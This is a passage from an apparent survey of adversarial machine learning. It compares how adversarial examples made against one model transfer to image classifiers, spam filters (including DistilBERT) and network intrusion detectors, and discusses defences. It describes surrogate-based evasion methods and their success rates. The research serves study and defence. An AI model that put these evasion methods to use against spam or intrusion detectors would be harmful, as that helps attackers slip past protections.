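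Testing a detector with an attack designed for another kind can be misleading, as a failed attack from the same year shows. Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked for only 0.025% of malicious PDF files against a support vector machine with a curved boundary. They suspected that the curvature protected it. Biggio and Roli attribute the failure to the attack, which they say was suited to linear classifiers and too simple for this one. Šrndić and Laskov themselves later used the method of Biggio and colleagues to evade nonlinear PDF detectors. Similarly, packets made for PAYL had failed against Anagram, but attacks fitted to Anagram had later succeeded.

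### Images that fool separately trained networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were not studying attackers. They wanted to know how stable a deep network's decisions were, and searched for the smallest change r to an image x that would make the network f give it a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

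They found changes too small for people to notice easily, and called the altered images "adversarial examples". They thought it natural to expect that the exact change would be an accident of one training run and so should not fool a different network.

To test this, they divided the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves with no images in common. Networks A and B learnt from one half and C from the other. A and C had the same design, while B had larger layers. The researchers altered test images until one network got them all wrong, then tried them on the other two. They also enlarged each change from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white, and tried again. The table gives the share of images that the second network got wrong:

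| Altered for | Tried on | What differed | Smallest change | Enlarged change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Design | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | Design | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C | Training images | 5.9% | 43% |
| C | A | Training images | 8.2% | 27% |
| B | C | Both | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | B | Both | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | A, B or C | – | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

The smallest changes that fooled one network transferred weakly to networks trained on the other half of the images. Those networks misclassified between 5% and 8% of the altered test images, compared with about 2% of the unaltered ones. Such small changes leave almost no margin for differences between networks, just as a spammer who stops adding words once a message passes one filter has little margin for getting past another. Enlarging the changes added margin and raised the error rate to between 22% and 50%. Sharing training images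 mattered more than sharing a design, since enlarged changes transferred almost completely between networks A and B, which had the same training images but different designs.

Szegedy and colleagues also compared six models trained on the same images. One linear model misclassified 21% to 25% of the images altered to fool four of the other five models, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images, so those figures are weak evidence of transfer. Two networks that made no errors on the unaltered images provide clearer evidence. One misclassified 20.3% of the images altered to fool the other, and the rate in the other direction was 6.6%. Random noise larger than either set of changes caused no errors in either network.

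A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called this transfer "the most intriguing fact" about adversarial examples. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave largely like linear models. In a weighted sum, many small changes in the right direction add up to a large one, which is also why a spammer can offset a sales pitch by adding words that each count slightly towards legitimate mail. They attributed the errors shared by separately trained networks to similarities in the weights the networks had learnt. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, says that the fundamental reasons for transfer are still poorly understood, and cites experiments in which it did not always occur.

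### Transfer between kinds of model

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured the effect across the main types of classifier and gave it a formal definition. If δₓ is the change to image x that fools model f, then transferability from f to another model f′ is the number of images in a set X whose label under f′ also changes:

Ω(f, f′) = |{ x ∈ X : f′(x) ≠ f′(x + δₓ) }|

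This is direct transfer, because the image goes to the second model unchanged. Papernot and colleagues distinguished transfer between models of the same type from transfer between models of different types. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), adds transfer between models that perform different tasks, such as finding objects in an image and outlining them. To measure transfer within one type, Papernot and colleagues divided 50,000 MNIST images into five sets and trained one model of each type on each set. More than 94% of altered images transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49% transferred between deep networks. Support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by the most similar training images, were more resistant.

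To compare types of model, they trained one of each on all 50,000 images. Of the images altered to fool logistic regression, 91.43% fooled the support vector machine and 87.42% fooled the decision tree. The decision tree was the most vulnerable target, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29%, and the deep network was the least, with rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. A majority vote of all five models misclassified up to 44.14% of the altered images. Fogla and colleagues had hoped that combining models would stop blending attacks. Here, voting gave only partial protection against images made to fool one of the five models.

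These rates are much higher than those of Szegedy and colleagues, but the changes to the images were also much larger. In the tests within one type of model, most attacks changed pixels by up to 0.3, about five times the average size of the smallest changes in the earlier experiment. Attacks on the decision tree altered images by about 1% on average, compared with 11.5% for most other models, so a low rate of transfer from the tree may reflect the smaller change rather than the type of model. The comparison also leaves out random noise, which Szegedy and colleagues had included.

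Papernot and colleagues then attacked classifiers whose workings they could not see. They uploaded the MNIST training images to Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services, which each built a classifier. Starting from 100 other images, they repeatedly trained a surrogate, used it to choose new images near the old ones, and asked the service to label them. After 800 queries, images altered to fool a logistic regression surrogate fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. According to Amazon's documentation, its service used logistic regression, which helps to explain the higher figure. Because the researchers had supplied the training images, they knew far more about the data than someone attacking a stranger's system would.

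They also added altered images to the Google classifier's training data and retrained it. Images produced with a new surrogate then fooled the retrained classifier 94.2% of the time. Lowd and Meek had worried about the same weakness in their own retraining defence.

### Who cited the early attacks

The papers from this decade differ in how much of the earlier security work they mention:

| Paper | Spam attacks cited | Traffic work cited |
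|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | *Adversarial Learning*, as an attack on linear classifiers | Fogla and colleagues, as a precedent for imitating legitimate data |
| Szegedy and colleagues | None | None |
| Papernot and colleagues | None | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Wittel and Wu, Lowd and Meek, Jorgensen and colleagues, as examples of evasion | Anagram, as research on evading intrusion detectors |
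| Biggio and Roli | Wittel and Wu, Lowd and Meek, as early attacks on spam filters | Fogla and colleagues, as an early improvised attack |

None of the five papers cites good-word or blending attacks as evidence of transfer. The omission is most surprising in the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues. They cite Fogla and colleagues for making attack traffic look normal, but not for estimating the target's profile from other traffic, even though that estimated profile was a surrogate trained on similar data. They do suggest that Lowd and Meek's queries could help an attacker choose good data for a surrogate.

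Papernot and colleagues cite Barreno and colleagues' 2006 paper, and they cite the 2013 paper for an earlier way to attack support vector machines. They also write that previous work in the field had assumed knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters. But the limited-knowledge attacker in the 2013 paper knew the type of model and not its parameters, and the attackers in Lowd and Meek's query experiments knew neither.

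### The dispute over priority

Biggio and Roli date the study of attacks on machine learning to 2004, with Dalvi and colleagues' work on spam, and call it a misconception that it began in 2014 with Szegedy and colleagues' conference paper. They describe Lowd and Meek's padded messages as among the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. The field had its own workshop by 2007. In Biggio and Roli's view, deep-learning researchers independently rediscovered several of its ideas, including the use of surrogates. Attacks through a surrogate defeated distillation, a defence for deep networks, and Biggio and Roli see in those attacks the idea behind their own limited-knowledge attacker.

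They also claim priority for showing transfer. In one passage, they write that the 2013 PDF paper was the first to show transfer between learning algorithms. In another, they describe it more narrowly as the first experiment to show that adversarial examples can transfer when the same algorithm learns from different data. The narrower description fits the experiment, in which surrogate and target were always of the same type. Even that claim depends on what counts as an adversarial example. Fogla and colleagues made the limited-knowledge comparison in 2006, though not under that name. They fitted packets to an artificial profile, scored them on the target's real one and reported how much worse the packets did there. Biggio and colleagues added a method that works on any classifier with a smooth score, and a standard way to vary what the attacker knows.

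The image results were arguably new because of how the classifiers were related and how small the changes were. A surrogate imitates its target, so some transfer is to be expected. Good words also have an obvious reason to work on many filters, since legitimate correspondents use them and spammers mostly do not. No similar reason was apparent for faint patterns of pixels. Szegedy and colleagues' networks A and C had learnt from different images, and neither was built to imitate the other, yet changes too faint to matter to a person carried over between them more often than random noise did. The researchers found this more surprising than transfer between networks of different designs.

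The two networks still learnt from two halves of the same carefully prepared collection, so they were less independent than two companies' spam filters. Karlberger and colleagues' test on Gmail was the early experiment closest to the two-company case, and it found a small and uncertain rise in missed spam.

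## Measured transfer between spam filters and between traffic detectors, 2017 to 2026

A full test of transfer produces a table in which each row is a model that the attacker altered inputs to fool, and each column is a model tested on those same inputs. The diagonal shows how well each attack worked on its own model. Szegedy and colleagues published such tables for images, as did Papernot and colleagues. The early experiments on spam and network traffic produced no such table, and most later researchers have reported only a row or two.

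### A thousand probes of each target

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, simulated an attacker who knows which features a classifier uses and what values they can take, but nothing else. The attacker sends 1,000 probes, notes which ones the target accepts, and fits a linear support vector machine to the answers. This surrogate then screens 2,000 new points for the attack. The ten collections of data included Spambase, with 4,600 emails, and KDD99, with 494,021 network connections. The table gives the share of attack points that each target accepted as legitimate:

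| Target | Spambase | KDD99 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 71% | 93% |
| Nearest neighbours | 99% | 93% |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 84% | 99% |
| Decision tree | 11% | 54% |
| Random forest (50 decision trees) | 98% | 27% |
| Google's prediction service | 100% | 100% |

The attacker fitted a new surrogate to each target, so these are results for surrogate estimation. They are uneven, and using a surrogate of the same type as the target gave no clear advantage. On Spambase, the linear surrogate did worse against the linear target than against nearest neighbours or the random forest.

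The high figures are weaker evidence of evasion than they appear, because the attacker did not start from a spam message or an intrusion and could use any combination of feature values that the target would accept. Google's classifier accepted every attack point on Spambase, although the surrogate fitted to it classified only 48.1% of the real emails correctly. A surrogate that poor could hardly have guided the attack, and the service probably accepted almost any point of that kind. Most of Spambase's features are word frequencies, and a point chosen freely within their ranges can have very high frequencies for dozens of words at once, which is impossible in an email. Sethi and Kantardzic give no acceptance rate for random points, which would have shown how much the surrogate contributed.

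### A filter with no good words

The good-word attack starts from a real message and adds to it. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, blocked it by building a filter that has no good words. They trained logistic regression under the rule that no word's weight may fall below zero. The filter classes a message as spam when

Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ ≥ |b|, with every wᵢ ≥ 0

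where xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the message and 0 if it does not, and |b| is the amount of evidence that the filter requires. Legitimate mail still affects training, because it helps to set |b|, but no word can lower a message's score. In the earlier example, "minutes" brought a message containing "money" down from 3.0 to 0.9. Under this rule "minutes" would have a weight of zero, and the message would keep whatever score "money" gave it.

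Fleshman and colleagues tested the rule on two public collections, using the 10,000 most common words in each. Their attacker could read the filter's weights and add the best words to every spam message:

| Collection | Added words that got all spam past the ordinary filter | Accuracy, ordinary filter | Accuracy, non-negative filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2006 | 7 | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| TREC 2007 | 4 | 99.7% | 93.6% |

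Adding words to spam does not help it evade the non-negative filter, whether the words came from another filter or from a newspaper. However, errors on ordinary mail rose about fivefold on the 2006 collection and about twentyfold on the 2007 one. The filter can no longer use words typical of a colleague's message to offset a mention of money in legitimate mail. Jorgensen and colleagues had met the same problem when they trained logistic regression only on spammy words. Fleshman and colleagues suggest keeping both filters and switching to the non-negative one when an attack seems to be under way.

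The guarantee also holds only if added text cannot lower the value of any feature. In a parallel test on malicious programs, 0.6% of the files still evaded a non-negative detector because the added bytes had displaced some end-of-file padding, which the detector had learnt to treat as slightly suspicious. A spam filter that measured each word's share of the message would have a similar weakness, because added text reduces the share of words that indicate spam.

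### One filter's word scores tried on six filters

A spammer who cannot gain anything by adding words has to remove or disguise the bad ones. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, tried both on six deep-learning filters, all trained on the same mail from the Enron collection. They did not set out to measure transfer, but part of their experiment amounts to one row of a transfer table. They fed single words to one filter, an LSTM (a network that reads text in order), and used its spam scores to choose which words to alter for all six. They altered both spam and ham, about equal in number, so a filter that guessed would be right about half the time. These are the filters' accuracies:

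| Filter | No attack | Words deleted | Letters inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, source of the scores | 98.6% | 65.4% | 64.4% |
| LSTM with an attention layer | 99.1% | 80.5% | 79.9% |
| Fully connected network | 98.4% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Convolutional network | 98.9% | 77.6% | 77.1% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.7% | 85.4% |
| DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model | 97.3% | 81.3% | 63.7% |

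Every filter lost at least 11 percentage points, and the LSTM that supplied the scores lost the most. The second LSTM lost slightly less than the convolutional network, so having a similar design to the first LSTM did not make the attack transfer better. DistilBERT lost twice as much from inserted letters as from deleted words, which suggests that misspellings harm its performance whichever words the attacker picks.

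The experiment lacks a comparison with randomly chosen words, so it is hard to say how much of this is transfer. The pattern was also less consistent when Hotoğlu and colleagues used a second scoring method, which measured how far the LSTM's output changed when they masked each word. When they deleted words based on these scores, the LSTM lost only 1.9 points but DistilBERT lost 9.4, so the filter used to score the words was no longer the worst affected.

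Their review of earlier work describes a study that came closer to direct transfer. Gu and colleagues (2021) altered text messages to fool a naive Bayes filter, sometimes by adding a single word. The altered messages also disrupted logistic regression, a decision tree and a linear support vector machine.

Hotoğlu and colleagues also had the language model GPT-3.5 write 500 spam and 500 ordinary emails. DistilBERT classified 71% of them correctly, but the other five filters classified only 32% to 46% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Nobody had used a filter to design these emails. The five filters were trained on one collection of older mail and failed on text from another source, much as SpamBayes had performed differently on public mail and on Meyer's own.

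### From a neural network to decision trees

Network traffic has a fuller transfer table. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, a different group from the one that attacked a spam filter through 500 messages, made attacks on several surrogates and tried them on several targets. They used recorded traffic from two public collections. In one test, they altered records of traffic from the Mirai botnet. The first column below shows a standard attack made on a simple neural network, which changes the features that most influence that network's output. The second shows their own method. The figures are the share of altered records that each detector missed:

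| Detector | Standard attack on one neural network | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| The same neural network | 90% | 85% |
| AlertNet (neural network) | 88% | 83% |
| FS-Net (recurrent neural network) | 72% | 83% |
| Random forest | 0% | 63% |
| XGBoost (trees built in sequence) | 7% | 59% |
| KitNET (anomaly detector) | 1% | 70% |
| DiFF-RF (anomaly detector) | 5% | 57% |

The standard attack transferred well to other neural classifiers but hardly at all to trees or anomaly detectors. The anomaly detector KitNET is made of neural networks, but it learns to reproduce normal traffic and flags whatever it reproduces badly. It therefore has no boundary between known attacks and normal traffic for the altered records to cross. Attacks made on one tree-based model often worked on another, but less often on other types of model.

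To handle this variety, Zhang and colleagues built a surrogate model that combined neural networks and trees. They then changed only the features that both mattered to its decisions and responded strongly to small changes. Their attack did slightly worse than the standard attack on the original neural network, but much better on every detector that the standard attack had failed to fool. An attacker who does not know the target's type can therefore prepare for several types at once.

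They attribute transfer to these fragile features, which different models learn to rely on. Their attack succeeded less often as they removed these features from the detector, and barely worked once they removed them all. This fits the older result with Anagram, which caught the packets made for PAYL because it measured something else about them. Swapping one classifier for another while keeping the same measurements may offer much less protection than changing the measurements.

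The attacker needed little data. Attacks using a surrogate trained on 1% of the target's training set succeeded 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the target. Because the sample came from the target's own training set, the test shows only that a small sample can be enough, as Fogla and colleagues had shown with eight packets. It does not support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the attack works even when the target's data are unavailable. Success depended more on how many of the features the attacker knew. An attacker who knew 20% of them succeeded 47% to 78% of the time, and one who knew 80% succeeded at least 89% of the time.

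### One surrogate and fourteen other detectors

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) tested transfer from one model to many more detectors and found a different order. Alatawi altered records of malicious traffic using eight attack methods against one neural network, then tested the altered records, without further changes, on fourteen other detectors. The records summarised network connections by quantities such as size and duration, and all fifteen models were trained on the same set of records.

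The published detection rates pool 230,879 unaltered attacks with 205,224 altered ones. Subtracting the unaltered part gives an estimate for the altered records alone:

| Detector | Unaltered attacks missed | Altered attacks missed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | 8% | 82% |
| Random forest | 3% | 71% |
| Decision tree | 3% | 62% |
| XGBoost | 3% | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 22% | 45% |
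| A second neural network | 9% | 32% |
| LightGBM (trees built in sequence) | 2% | 25% |

Over all fifteen detectors, the estimates average 56%. This agrees with the average success rate in Alatawi's results, although the abstract gives 41%.

Here the trees mostly fared worse than the second neural network, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found with their standard attack. XGBoost and LightGBM work in similar ways, yet one missed twice as many altered attacks as the other. Transfer between types of model was uneven in both studies, and neither gives a rule for predicting it. The size of the changes may explain part of the difference. Alatawi rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so if a few connections are enormous, a small step on that scale is a large change to an ordinary connection. Such a step, in any direction, could push a record across a tree's sharp cutoffs. The experiment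 did not test this by altering records at random by the same amount.

The attack method mattered as much as the target. Two of the three methods that transferred best raise the surrogate's error as far as a set limit allows, while a method that searches for very small changes succeeded 47% of the time on average. As with the spammer, margin explains part of this difference, but it cannot explain all of it, because the third of the best methods, DeepFool, also searches for the smallest change.

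### When combining detectors helps

Combining detectors did little to stop these attacks. Alatawi combined nine of the best detectors in three ways. The altered records got past a majority vote 60% of the time, an average of the nine outputs 55% of the time, and a further model trained to combine them 52% of the time. LightGBM alone did better than any of these. A majority vote protects a network only if most of the detectors catch the same altered record, and all nine used the same features. SpamAssassin had held up against synonyms because one of its tests checked links, which the attack did not change.

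Alatawi got a far better result by retraining. An ensemble based on LightGBM, trained on altered records as a separate class, let through only 3% of them. But the test records came from the same eight methods and the same surrogate as the training records, so this defence has the weakness that Lowd and Meek had noted in theirs. Another classifier identified with 97% accuracy which method had produced a record. The methods evidently leave recognisable marks, and the ensemble may have learnt those marks instead of features that records altered by other methods would share.

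### What surrogate and target had in common

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS*, argue that research on transfer between intrusion detectors makes the attacker's task too easy. They reviewed seven studies, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, and found that each relied on some similarity between surrogate and target. In two of them, both models were trained on the same dataset. Companies often train detectors on private traffic and choose their own features, so an outsider's surrogate could differ from the target in both training data and features.

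They propose scoring each experiment by how much the two models share:

score = α · (feature overlap) + β · (similarity of design) + γ · (similarity of data)

Feature overlap is the number of features that both models use, divided by the number that either uses. If one detector uses 40 features, another uses 50, and they share 30, the overlap is 30/60, or 0.5. When the overlap is high, transfer is likely, but the experiment is far from real conditions.

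A weighted sum may overestimate transfer between two detectors that have no features in common. An attack that consists of altered feature values cannot be tried on the second detector, however similar their designs and data. This limit does not apply to altered packets, which can be sent to any detector.

The objection about data also applies to Alatawi's later experiment, since its fifteen models shared one training set. Sharing training data can greatly affect transfer, as Szegedy and colleagues found with networks trained on separate halves of one image collection. A comparable test for intrusion detectors would train the surrogate on one organisation's traffic and the target on another's.

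### Feature values that no packet could produce

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* that an attacker can recolour any pixel in an image without making the image invalid, but an altered network packet must keep a valid structure and still do the attacker's work. Many experiments avoid this problem by leaving the traffic unchanged and altering the numbers that a detector computes from it.

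Those numbers constrain one another. A connection of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average packet size of 500 bytes, so an attack that lowers only the average to 300 describes a connection that cannot exist. Alatawi altered feature values in this way, and presents the results as a test of how sensitive the models are, not of whether anyone could send such traffic. Zhang and colleagues left some features untouched to preserve the protocol and the attack's function, kept the others within the range seen for that type of attack, and recalculated values that depend on one another. These stricter rules exclude many impossible records, but a record that satisfies them still has to be turned into packets.

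Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, altered the traffic itself. Their attacker has no access to the target's classifier or its decisions, and trains a surrogate in its place. Starting from malicious traffic t, the attacker looks for a version t̂ that minimises

C′(E′(t̂)) + λ · L(t̂, t)

where E′ computes features from traffic, C′ is the surrogate's probability that those features are malicious, and L measures how much the traffic has changed. The weight λ sets how much the attacker minds the extra effort. The search covers only alterations designed to keep the attack working.

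This is hard to solve directly because feature values cannot simply be converted back into traffic. Han and colleagues therefore first find feature values for which the surrogate's classification is uncertain, then search for the permitted change to the traffic whose features come closest to them. In half of their test cases on Kitsune, the detection system built around KitNET, more than 97% of the altered traffic evaded detection. Ennaji and colleagues describe another attack of this kind, in which packets were altered without changing their function and then tested on three other detectors. They add that in this test too, the surrogate and targets shared features and data.

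Fogla and colleagues had already met part of this objection in their 2006 blending attacks, because they scored whole packets and counted the bytes needed to decode the attack. Their method does not carry over directly, because PAYL inspected the contents of packets, which encryption now often hides. Han and colleagues therefore attacked detectors that rely on features such as packet sizes and timing. They also tested a defence that removes the features their attack manipulated most, and in most cases it cut the evasion rate by more than half.
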